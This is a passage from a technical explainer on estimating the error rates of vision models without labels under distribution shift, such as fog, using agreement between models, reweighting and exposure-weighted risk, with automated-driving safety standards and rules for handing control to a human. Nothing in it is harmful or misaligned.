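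Detectors pose a further difficulty because they usually produce no score to average for a sign they miss. One way to estimate error without labels is to switch off random parts of a network and see whether its boxes move. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) describes this earlier idea and proposes an estimator that also uses the detector's confidence scores. The paper tests the estimator on images corrupted at graded levels of severity. Both methods would still have little to measure if a sign were so faint that the detector never proposed a box for it.

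### Agreement between models

If two models give different answers for the same image, at least one is wrong, so their disagreement provides information about error without any labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran many neural networks, more than 150 in most tests, on familiar and shifted data and measured how often each pair gave the same answer. On many shifts, agreement on the shifted data was almost a straight-line function of agreement on the familiar data, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Nearly the same line related the networks' accuracy on the shifted data to their accuracy on the familiar data.

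A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it for accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + *b*

Here Φ⁻¹ is the transformation, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and *a* and *b* come from the agreement data. In a test with artificial fog on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, *a* was 0.870 and *b* was −0.239. For a model with 95% accuracy on clear images, the formula predicts 88.3% accuracy in fog. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

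They also developed a more elaborate version that uses the agreement among the models in question. The table shows how far its estimates were off on average, in percentage points, alongside the same figures for the confidence methods. The second column shows how closely the agreement data followed a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Shift | Fit of the line (R²) | Agreement | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Average confidence |
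|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 4.47 |
| Artificial snow | 0.974 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 5.49 | 5.94 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 2.89 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 13.30 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 4.46 |

Developers can compute how well the line fits without labels, so a poor fit is a useful warning that the estimates may be unreliable. For the cancer tissue and wildlife camera data, the points were scattered and the estimates were poor. Baek and colleagues present this check as the method's main advantage because the confidence methods have no equivalent.

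A good fit does not guarantee a good estimate, though. On CIFAR-10.2, a new set of the same kind of photographs, the fit was 0.996, but the slope was 0.839 for agreement and 0.768 for accuracy, and the estimate was off by 3.93 points. Agreement is also a poor way to detect mistakes that all the networks share. If they all learned from the same pictures of stop signs, they may all mistake the red advertising boards for stop signs.

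The method requires several networks, but they don't all have to run in the car, because a developer can run recorded images through them afterwards. Saved copies of a single network from different stages of its training can also be used. In two tests, the estimates from such copies were off by an average of 2.2 and 3.6 points. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimators become unreliable when all their evidence comes from the model under test, and adds a large general-purpose model as a second source. The second model should help most where the two models make different mistakes.

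### Giving old labels new weights

Another approach keeps the old labels but changes how much each one counts. Suppose 90% of a developer's labelled images show clear air and 10% show fog, and the error rate is 2% in clear air and 20% in fog, or 3.8% overall. If the car now spends half its time in fog, each foggy image should count five times (50% divided by 10%) and each clear image 0.56 times (50% divided by 90%). The reweighted error rate is 11%.

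In general, each labelled image receives the weight

*w*(*x*) = density of *x* in the target data / density of *x* in the source data

and the estimated error is the weighted share of wrong answers. This works under two conditions. The labelled data must include some of everything the car now meets, because no weight can make up for having no foggy images at all. And similar inputs must have the same chance of error in both sets.

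The density ratio is very hard to estimate for camera images because each image consists of millions of numbers and no two are alike. Researchers therefore replace each image with a short summary. Garg and colleagues tried using only the model's confidence score as the summary, and the resulting accuracy estimate was off by 10.1 percentage points on corrupted ImageNet images.

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (August 2026) applied reweighting to real road tests. Lu, Wang and colleagues, of Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi, wanted to compare software versions that had driven in different traffic. If a new version has a smoother week, the software may be better or the streets may have been quieter. To isolate the effect of traffic, they kept the software version the same within each comparison.

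The main data set contained about 177,000 recordings of 10 to 15 seconds each, in which another road user cut in on the car. A neural network condensed each recording into 64 numbers that describe the layout of the road and the movements of the car and nearby road users. The correction then took three steps.

1. A classifier tried to tell from the 64 numbers which of two periods a recording came from. An accuracy near 50% means that the periods are indistinguishable. For different weeks in the same region it reached about 53%, and for different regions in the same week 66.5%.
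2. If the difference was moderate, the software searched for groups of similar recordings that were more common in one period than in the other. It found more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that made the car slow down.
3. Each recording in such a group received a weight equal to the group's share in the new period divided by its share in the old one, up to a limit. All other recordings kept a weight of 1.

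Lu and colleagues adjusted one week's results to predict those of two later weeks. The predictions differed from the true figures by 0.96% and 0.50%. These are relative errors, so if the true rate were 10%, an error of 0.96% would put the estimate off by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Lu and colleagues predicted the share of recordings with an uncomfortable driving event. DiDi's cars compute a discomfort score from their own movements and those of surrounding traffic, and they counted a recording as uncomfortable if the score passed a set limit. They could check their predictions because the cars also computed this score in the later weeks. The study did not test whether the method predicts crashes or perception errors. If a car misses a stop sign and rolls through an empty junction at constant speed, the recording may well count as comfortable.

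The three weeks were also much alike, so the unadjusted figures may have been fairly close already. An experiment with artificial data gives a better idea of how much the adjustment can help. The true rate was 41.0%, the unadjusted estimate was 34.7% and the adjusted estimate was 39.2%, so the adjustment removed 71% of the estimate's error.

The method can't correct for larger shifts. It searches for groups only when the classifier's accuracy is roughly between 51% and 60%, so a move to another region, where the classifier's accuracy is 66.5%, would trigger a warning but no correction. When Lu and colleagues used a summary of 128 numbers instead of 64, the search found no groups to reweight. The 64-number summary also includes no camera images or measure of visibility. If traffic moved the same way in fog as in clear air, the method would treat the two conditions as the same, even if the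 car's perception was much worse in one of them.

### Why no method works for every shift

Rules about turning right at a red light show why every method of estimating error without labels needs assumptions. If a car turns right at 100 red lights, it makes no errors in a city that allows this and 100 errors in a city that forbids it. The camera images can be identical in both cities, in which case any method that uses only the images and the model's outputs must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 0% is correct in the first city but off by 100 percentage points in the second. An estimate of 50% has the smallest worst-case error, but it is still off by 50 points in both cities.

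More images, better calibration on the source data or more models would not help, because the images do not contain the missing information. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without restrictions on the model, we can work out its accuracy on new data only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine how likely each answer is to be correct for each new input.

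Even when only a few kinds of shift are possible, unlabeled data may not be enough to determine the error rate. Garg and colleagues show this with a mathematical example, but a simpler one is medical screening, with invented numbers. Suppose 10% of the people screened have a disease. A shadow appears on the scans of 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, and the software reports disease whenever a scan has a shadow, so it is wrong for 20% of people. Later, the share of scans with a shadow rises from 26% to 50%.

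One possible cause is an outbreak that has made half the people sick. A sick person still has an 80% chance of a shadow and a healthy person a 20% chance, so the error rate stays at 20%. Statisticians call this label shift. Or other clinics may have started referring people whose earlier scans showed a shadow. A person with a shadow then has the same chance of being sick as before, about 31%, and most of the new shadows are false alarms. This is covariate shift, and the error rate rises to 36%. Analysts cannot tell the two cases apart from the scans alone, but they can calculate the error rate if they assume one of them. Under covariate shift, they reweight the labelled cases by how common each input has become, and under label shift by how common each correct answer has become.

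The other methods also rest on assumptions. Average confidence requires good calibration on the new data, and the difference of confidences requires overconfidence to stay constant. Thresholded confidence requires the threshold that matched the error rate on the old data to also match the error rate on the new data. The agreement method requires the lines for agreement and accuracy to coincide. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists other assumptions from the literature, such as that the mix of correct answers stays nearly the same or that only some features of the data change.

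Knowing what caused a shift can make an assumption about it reasonable. Fog doesn't change what a stop sign means, so covariate shift is a sensible starting assumption for fog, though the labelled data must still include fog of similar density.

A few new labels can test an assumption directly. If people label 100 randomly chosen images from a foggy morning and find 10 errors, the error rate for that morning is about 10%, give or take 6 points. The result comes too late for that drive, but it shows whether the label-free estimate was accurate and whether to rely on it on the next foggy morning. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* develops a method that combines labelled and unlabelled examples.

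### The error rate of a condition and the error in one image

Even a perfect estimate of the error rate would not show which sign a car has misread. In the worked example, thresholded confidence matched the error count in clear air because two scores were below 0.75 and the model had made two errors. But only one of those scores (0.55) belonged to a wrong answer. The other (0.70) belonged to a right answer, and the second wrong answer scored 0.88. If the car handed over control whenever a score fell below 0.75, it would make one unnecessary handover and miss one necessary handover in these ten images.

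The estimate does not depend on which answers were wrong. Shuffling the ten scores among the ten images would leave the estimated error rate at 20%, but the scores would no longer contain any information about individual images. Calibration has the same limitation. A model that gives every output a score of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot help decide at which signs to hand control to a person.

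Scores that work well on familiar data can also mislead about single outputs when some inputs are of a kind absent from the training data. Ovadia and colleagues tested this with DNA sequences from bacteria that were in the training data and from bacteria that were not. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time on outputs with a confidence of at least 0.9.

An error rate for a condition can still guide decisions that apply to the whole condition, such as whether the car should drive in this fog at all, or how fast. But estimating it takes time, because it requires many independent images. With 100 independent images and a true error rate of 10%, an estimate would typically be off by about 3 percentage points even if the method had no other flaw. Consecutive frames are far from independent, since a camera can record 30 images of the same sign in a second. A car that has just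 entered a fog bank may therefore reach the junction before it has passed enough signs for an estimate.

The decision at the junction concerns a single sign, so the system needs the probability that its output for that sign is wrong. Runtime monitors are designed to estimate this probability or a substitute for it, for instance from the output's confidence score or the distance between the current image and the training data.

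## How does an error rate become an estimate of risk?

A test on perturbed data gives an error rate for each condition, such as 5% in fog. To estimate risk, an engineer also needs to know how often the car drives in that condition and how much harm an error causes there. The first quantity, called exposure, is the share of operating time, distance or encounters that falls under the condition.

### Weighting errors by exposure

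Suppose a fleet approaches 100,000 stop signs, 90% of them in clear weather, 8% in rain and 2% in fog. Its software misses 0.1% of the signs in clear weather, 0.5% in rain and 5% in fog. (These figures are invented.) The software then misses 90 signs in clear weather, 40 in rain and 100 in fog, for a total of 230, or 0.23% of all the signs. Fog accounts for about 43% of the misses, although only 2% of the approaches are in fog.

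Averaging the three error rates with equal weight, as many benchmarks do with their corruption types, gives 1.87%, which is about eight times too high. The average can also make worse software look better. If an update halves the miss rate in fog but doubles it in clear weather, the average falls from 1.87% to 1.07%, even though the fleet misses 270 signs instead of 230.

The next table changes the original example by replacing clear weather with extra fog. The last row weights each miss by its harm, with a clear-weather miss counting as 1.

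| Change to the example | Clear | Rain | Fog | Total | Share from fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 40 | 100 | 230 | 43% |
| Fog on 1% of approaches | 91 | 40 | 50 | 181 | 28% |
| Fog on 10% of approaches | 82 | 40 | 500 | 622 | 80% |
| A miss in fog does three times the harm | 90 | 40 | 300 | 430 | 70% |

The software is the same in every row. If an operator moves the fleet from a place with 1% fog to one with 10% fog, the number of misses more than triples, and the operator can predict this without testing the software again. The severity figure is harder to obtain. Drivers on the crossing road see the car later in fog, but they may also be going more slowly, so a miss could do either more or less harm than in clear weather.

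Weighting by exposure can hide defects that appear only in very rare conditions. If the software missed every sign in a condition that occurs once in 100,000 approaches, the total would rise only from 230 to about 231. DGITM (2023) concludes that testing selected scenarios, regardless of how common they are, supplements the weighted total and does not contradict an approach based on frequency.

### Risk as expected loss

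Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, put this calculation into a general form. They worked at Volkswagen and the German company neurocat, and took their definition of risk from statistical decision theory, where it means the average loss that a way of making decisions produces over the situations it meets. For a model *f*,

risk = ∫∫ *L*(*f*(*x* + δ)) d*P*ₓ(δ) d*P*(*x*)

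Here *x* is an input, such as a camera image, and *P* describes how often each input occurs in a stated environment. The perturbation δ could be fog or sensor noise, and *P*ₓ describes how often each perturbation occurs with input *x*. The loss function *L* converts the model's output into damage. The double integral is therefore the average loss over all inputs and perturbations, weighted by how often each occurs. If the loss is 1 for a missed sign and 0 otherwise, the risk in the stop-sign example is 0.23%.

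Research on adversarial perturbations, which are changes an attacker designs to make a model fail, uses a different average. This average, called adversarial risk, takes the worst permitted perturbation of each image. Schwerdtner and colleagues consider it suitable for attacks but not for general risk, because it leaves out how likely each perturbation is. They would rather have a developer address a harmful perturbation that occurs regularly than a more damaging one that cannot occur in practice.

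The loss function has to reflect how serious each error is. Overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement is less serious than overlooking one on a surface the software has classified as drivable, so a plain count of misclassified pixels would be a poor loss function. Schwerdtner and colleagues left the design of a detailed loss function for driving to others.

In practice a tester samples images and perturbations and averages the losses. Running the network is the expensive part, so they store each result in a four-dimensional table, which they call a risk tensor:

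*R*(*i*, *j*, *k*, *l*) = *L*ᵢ(*f*(*x*ⱼ + δₖₗ))

An entry holds the loss under loss function *i* for image *j* with sample *l* of perturbation type *k*. The tester can later average the entries that belong to one scenario, such as city streets in fog, and obtain what Schwerdtner and colleagues call a key risk indicator. A weighted sum then gives the total:

risk = Σᵢ αᵢ × (indicator for scenario *i*), with Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

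The weights αᵢ are the exposures. If the fleet moves to a foggier city, only the weights change, so nobody has to run the network again. The separate indicators also show which scenarios the risk comes from.

Schwerdtner and colleagues tried the method on 20 ResNets that classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The networks had 72 or 114 layers and were trained in different ways. The perturbations included changes in brightness and contrast, shadows, rotations, three kinds of noise, artificial rain and fog, and three methods of attack. Adding noise and ordinary image alterations to the training images improved resistance to random noise and to attacks by similar amounts, as did adding adversarial noise. Replacing the usual training objective with guided complement entropy made the networks much more resistant to attacks but left their resistance to other perturbations about the same. Changing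 the objective would therefore reduce risk considerably where attackers are active but hardly at all elsewhere.

The case study shows how to calculate a score better than it shows how to assess risk. Its loss records only whether the predicted category changed, and its final score is an unweighted mean of the indicators, so the score has the same weakness as the 1.87% in the stop-sign example. Schwerdtner and colleagues say that a user could choose other weights, and that someone still has to create meaningful loss functions and data distributions for each application.

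### The Liverpool model

Three weather conditions make a coarse division of everything a camera can see. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, developed a model at the University of Liverpool and partner institutions that uses much smaller divisions. It estimates the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong:

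λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ × λᵢ

The sum runs over small cells of the space of possible inputs. Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*. Software engineers call the full set of these probabilities the operational profile. λᵢ is the share of inputs in cell *i* that the model misclassifies. Estimating the sum takes four steps.

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct answer.
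2. Estimate from operating data how likely each cell is.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count the errors. This is the robustness evidence, because it measures how the model copes with small changes to an input.
4. Add up the weighted results and calculate an upper confidence bound.

In their main demonstration, Dong and colleagues used points on a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. They report an average error over the cells of 0.30% without weights and 0.49% with them. The errors lay mostly near the boundary between the two categories, where inputs were also common. With handwritten digits, the weights made the estimate much lower instead.

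Images have too many possible cells for this. Dong and colleagues therefore used a second neural network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the operational profile from those numbers, and tested a random sample of cells.

The model depends on several assumptions, which Dong and colleagues list openly:

- The data represent actual operation. They concede that this may fail, because developers usually collect balanced training data. A driving data set could be 20% fog for a fleet that meets fog 2% of the time.
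- The cells are small enough to contain only one correct answer, and inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
- In a cell without labelled data, the model is more accurate than random guessing. Its own majority answer then counts as the correct one.
- The estimates for different cells are independent of each other, and so are successive inputs.
- In the version for images, the choice of which cells to test is the main source of uncertainty, so the uncertainty in the profile and in each cell's error rate is negligible.

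The rule for empty cells is probably the most troublesome. If a model gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method records no errors there. This may be one reason the estimate of 0.49% is so far below the model's 1.8% error on ordinary test data. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's robustness. The upper confidence bound is only slightly above the estimate (0.4899% against 0.4891%) because it covers sampling error but not mistaken assumptions.

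### From a missed frame to a collision

The stop-sign example counted whole approaches, whereas a perturbation test usually counts images. Converting an error rate per image into an error rate per approach depends heavily on whether errors in successive frames are independent.

Suppose the software misses the sign in 5% of foggy frames and the car has ten frames in which to find it. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing it in all ten would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But successive frames show the same sign through the same fog, so the errors are probably correlated. For example, the sign might be invisible in every frame on 1% of approaches, perhaps because a low sun lights the fog from behind. If the software misses about 4% of frames at random on the other approaches, the error rate per frame is still 5%, but the chance of missing all ten is about 1%, roughly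 a hundred billion times the estimate that assumed independence.

Accuracy per image is the same in both cases, so a tester has to perturb whole recordings and count runs of consecutive misses to tell them apart. The perturbation also has to stay consistent from frame to frame, because fresh random noise in every frame would make the errors look more independent than they are on the road.

*The missing link* (2021) proposes a formal method for this step. Engineers first bound the rate of each error pattern in single frames, then use a "linking expression" to bound the probability of a hazardous sequence of errors. In one example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle lead to a wrong estimate of its speed, and the car turns left in front of it. The linking expression can differ between conditions because rain, for instance, may cause many errors in the same sequence.

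Simulations confirm that the length of a gap in detection matters as well as the number of missed frames. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose as the car detected the other vehicle in more frames, until it did so in about 75% of them. Further detections made no difference. A car that rarely detected the vehicle could still avoid a collision if each gap was short.

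*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) gives an idea of how brief a perception error can be and still lead to a collision. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the simulated car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the gap between the vehicles shrank to less than a metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without the error. These figures come from one simulated controller, and another that remembered the vanished vehicle for longer might do better.

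A second sensor or detector can catch what the first one misses, but here too the errors may coincide. Take two detectors that both have the error rates of the stop-sign example and miss 0.23% of signs overall. Multiplying 0.23% by itself suggests that both miss the same sign about 5 times in a million approaches. Now do the multiplication separately for each condition:

0.90 × 0.001² + 0.08 × 0.005² + 0.02 × 0.05² = 0.0000529

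The result is 53 times in a million, ten times the earlier figure, and nearly all of these cases occur in fog. This calculation still assumes that the two detectors err independently within each condition, so the true figure is even higher if both tend to fail in the densest fog.

What follows a late detection depends on the braking margin. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a missed object by the constant deceleration that the car would need to avoid a collision. For a car that must stop at a line, this is

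deceleration = *v*² / (2 × (*d* − *v* × *r*))

where *v* is the speed, *d* the distance at which the software finds the sign and *r* the reaction time. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction, finding the sign at 40 metres requires 3.4 m/s². A dry road allows about 7.4. At 30 metres the requirement is 5.4, and at 20 metres it is 13.6, which no ordinary car can achieve. A car that finds the sign at 20 metres and brakes as hard as a dry road allows still crosses the line at about 20 mph.

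The traffic then determines whether a perception error hurts anyone. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) treats a collision as the product of a safety-relevant perception error and a potentially dangerous traffic situation. For example, failing to detect a vehicle ahead may have no consequences if that vehicle is moving faster than the automated car. The paper calls an error severe only if it can cause a collision in the two highest injury classes of ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics.

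False detections can do harm too. If the car brakes for an object that does not exist, a driver following very closely may be unable to react in time. In one case from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, a tracking program kept a false object about 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds, or 39 frames. Tracking carries detections over from one frame to the next, so it can fill in missed detections but can also prolong false ones.

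These steps extend the risk formula for the stop sign:

risk per approach = Σ over conditions (exposure × P(sign found too late or never) × P(collision, given that) × severity)

If one miss in a thousand leads to a collision, as at the invented farm crossing, the 230 misses lead to 0.23 collisions per 100,000 approaches. If one in twenty does, as at the busy junction, they lead to 11.5. The factors need to be multiplied within each condition before the results are added, because fog can raise several factors together. Multiplying their averages would understate the risk, for the same reason as with the two detectors.

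### How much an error-free test can show

Severe outcomes are rare enough that a test may produce none at all. Suppose *n* independent trials produce no error. If the true error probability is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

With 95% confidence, then, the error rate is below about 3/*n*. A single error during the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

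Showing that the software misses fewer than 0.1% of signs in fog takes 3,000 foggy approaches without a miss. If 2% of approaches are foggy, the fleet has to pass 150,000 signs to collect them. A developer can instead perturb 3,000 clear images by adding fog, which takes little time, but the result then applies only to artificial fog. If the images are 30 frames each of 100 signs, the test may amount to little more than 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate would be closer to 3% than to 0.1%.

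Showing that fatal crashes are rare enough takes an impractical amount of driving. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A thousand cars that each drive 500 miles a day would need 600 days. If 2% of their miles were in fog, showing the same for fog alone would take about 82 years, and a software update during that time would make it doubtful that the earlier miles still applied.

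Engineers can shorten such tests by splitting a rare event into more common ones. If a crash requires two safeguards to fail, checking that each fails at most once in 1,000 approaches takes about 3,000 trials per safeguard, while checking directly that both fail together at most once in a million takes about 3 million. This shortcut works only if the failures are independent, and there is little reason to expect that in the foggy junction example. It would be better to test the second safeguard on approaches where the first one failed, but these are rare because the first is designed to fail rarely.

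Dong and colleagues apply the split in reverse, starting with a tolerable rate of harm for the whole system and working back to a tolerable error rate for the classifier. They do this through a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine. The tolerable rate of harm is for regulators and society to decide. French railway law, for example, requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and many proposals for self-driving cars use human drivers as the benchmark.

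### Perturbation tests in a safety case

A manufacturer has to gather this evidence in a form that others can examine, usually a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. Three standards guide these arguments for automated cars.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, as when a working camera cannot see through fog. ISO names a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes, and considers such causes particularly relevant to machine learning. Manufacturers have to identify hazards and the conditions that trigger them, set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and evaluate known and unknown scenarios separately. Possible remedies include restricting the function and handing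 over authority. The standard also covers remote assistance where it can lead to hazards. The first edition is still current, but ISO lists it for revision, and a working draft of the second edition reached the study stage in July 2026.

Perturbation tests are best suited to evaluating known scenarios. ISO gives injecting potential triggering conditions as an example of a test, and adding fog to a recording is one way to do that. Perturbation tests help much less with finding scenarios that nobody has thought of.

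ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to the AI components of a vehicle. ISO acknowledges that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document therefore sets out principles for an argument that each project has to build, with clauses on safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in operation. An annex to the August 2024 draft covers distribution shift (data unlike the training data) and calibration. Hazard and risk analysis for the vehicle is outside the document's scope, so developers who follow it still have to get exposure and severity from work under the other standards. ISO marked this first edition for revision in February 2026. The German standards body DIN reports in *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*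 that work on a technical report about applying it to automotive cases began in June.

UL 4600 comes from UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards organisation. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) reports that the third edition, of March 2023, added self-driving lorries. That edition is still the most recent (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023). The safety case has to argue that the manufacturer has combined analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and road testing well enough, both for the first vehicle and, according to UL, for every software update. Perturbation tests are useful for updates because a developer can repeat them overnight on the same images.

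UL 4600 assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision. The scope of the second edition, ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), includes whether the vehicle correctly carries out a change of control, but excludes the risk that a driver fails to take control properly. A manufacturer of a level 3 car could therefore use UL 4600 to argue that the alert sounds at the right moment in fog, but would need other evidence that the driver can respond. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083, a newer document on automated driving, on the grounds that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for levels 3 to 5.

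In such a case, a result like "99.9% of signs found in artificial fog" would support one low-level claim in the argument, about the detector's error rate under a stated perturbation. The manufacturer would need separate evidence that real fog affects the detector in the same way, that the fleet meets fog no denser or more often than assumed, and that misses do not cluster in the same approaches to a sign. It would also need braking tests to confirm that the car can stop from the distance at which it detects the sign. Testing on more perturbed images would not strengthen weak evidence for any of these other claims.

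## Where should the deferral threshold lie?

A risk estimate shows how much harm to expect if the machine continues. To set a threshold, designers have to compare this with the harm to expect if someone else takes over. The oldest rule for this comparison comes from machines that read printed characters on documents such as cheques, and that can either name a character or reject it. Chow (1957) derived the design that minimises expected loss, given the loss assigned to each outcome.

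If an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection carries a loss of *d*, the expected loss from naming a character equals the probability that the name is wrong. The machine should therefore reject whenever that probability exceeds *d*. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) explains that, in practice, developers use estimated probabilities in this rule.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories and a rejection cost of 0.2. The machine chooses the first category if its probability is above 0.8, the second if that probability is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96, so the estimates need to be accurate mainly around these thresholds. If they are wrong there, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections,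 and a separate threshold for each category can do better.

The error rate also follows from the rejection rate, as Chow showed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that lowering the threshold from 10% to 9% makes the machine reject another 1% of all characters. Each of these had a 9% to 10% chance of being wrong, so the error rate falls by just under 0.1 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the error rate without labels, but only if the probabilities are right. Calibration tends to get worse as a distribution shift grows.

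### When the human can also be wrong

A fixed rejection cost doesn't suit a handover to a driver, because the driver may miss the stop sign too. The comparison then requires four quantities: the machine's and the human's error probabilities in the same case, *m* and *h*; the loss *L* from an error; and the loss *c* from the handover itself, including delay, nuisance and danger.

expected loss if the machine continues = *m* × *L*

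expected loss if it defers = *h* × *L* + *c*

Deferring is better when *m* × *L* > *h* × *L* + *c*. Dividing by *L* gives the threshold:

defer when *m* > *h* + *c*/*L*

If an error causes a loss of 1,000, a handover adds a loss of 10 and the human's error probability is 0.02, the threshold is 0.02 + 10/1,000 = 0.03. A machine with an error probability of 0.05 should defer, because the expected loss is 50 if it continues and 30 if it defers. If fog raises the human's error probability to 0.08 while the machine's stays at 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.09, and deferring would raise the expected loss from 50 to 90.

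The table adds two more invented situations. The machine's error probability is 0.05 in every row.

| Situation | *h* | *c* | *L* | Threshold | Loss if it continues | Loss if it defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy junction, clear air | 0.02 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 50 | 30 |
| Busy junction, fog | 0.08 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 50 | 90 |
| Busy junction, rushed handover | 0.02 | 40 | 1,000 | 0.06 | 50 | 60 |
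| Farm crossing, clear air | 0.02 | 10 | 20 | 0.52 | 1 | 10.4 |

At the farm crossing, a missed sign is fifty times less likely to cause a collision, so a handover is hardly ever worthwhile. No single confidence threshold is right in all four situations, even if the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. The rule maximises the benefit of deferral, as defined at the start, because it defers exactly the cases where the machine's risk exceeds the fallback's. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state the rule for any loss function. In their version, the machine defers when its expected loss exceeds the human's by at least the penalty for deferring. This also covers errors of unequal severity, for example if a driver who overlooks a sign usually notices the crossing traffic and brakes late.

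Here too, the driver's average error rate can be misleading. A driver might miss 2% of all stop signs but 30% of those half hidden by branches, and software also tends to have low confidence on the half-hidden signs. The 2% average would put the threshold at 0.03, but the right value for these signs is 0.31.

A car may have more than one fallback. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) assign each possible helper a penalty and choose the one with the lowest expected loss plus penalty. They also let the system acquire information for the helper, which is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty for acquiring it. In the foggy example, a display that shows the driver where the map places the sign might lower the driver's error probability from 0.08 to 0.03. If the display adds a penalty of 5, deferring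 has an expected loss of 45 and becomes slightly better than continuing. Stopping on the shoulder would be better still if its danger and delay amounted to a loss of 35.

### Choosing a threshold from a curve

Developers often lack figures for the human and for the costs. They can still measure what the machine does at each threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that the system keeps for itself, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. If every error counts as 1, then for a confidence threshold *t*

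coverage = P(confidence ≥ *t*)

selective risk = P(error, given confidence ≥ *t*)

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) provides points on such a curve for a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways. The last column shows the rate of missed handovers, which is coverage multiplied by selective risk.

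| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Missed handovers, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 61.3% | 51.5% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 35.7% | 8.2% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 0.01% |

The best threshold depends on how often the people who take the deferred cases make mistakes, which the curve doesn't show. Suppose clinicians err on 12% of these cases and handing a case over has no other downside. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 passes about 500 more cases to clinicians. The model gets roughly 88 of these (18%) wrong, so clinicians do better. Raising it again to 0.95 passes on another 210 cases, but the model gets only about 9% of these wrong, so it is better to leave them with the model. Of the thresholds in the table, 0.8 is therefore the best, though the gain is small. The model keeps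 only 3% of the cases, so the overall error rate is about 11.9%, compared with 12% if clinicians handled every case.

Selective risk doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold removes a band of cases, and accuracy on the rest improves only if the removed band was less accurate. Doku proves that selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if this holds for every band. The red advertising boards from the earlier example violate this condition. If the software scores the boards at 0.97 and half-hidden stop signs at 0.85, a threshold of 0.9 defers the signs it recognised and keeps the boards it mistook for signs.

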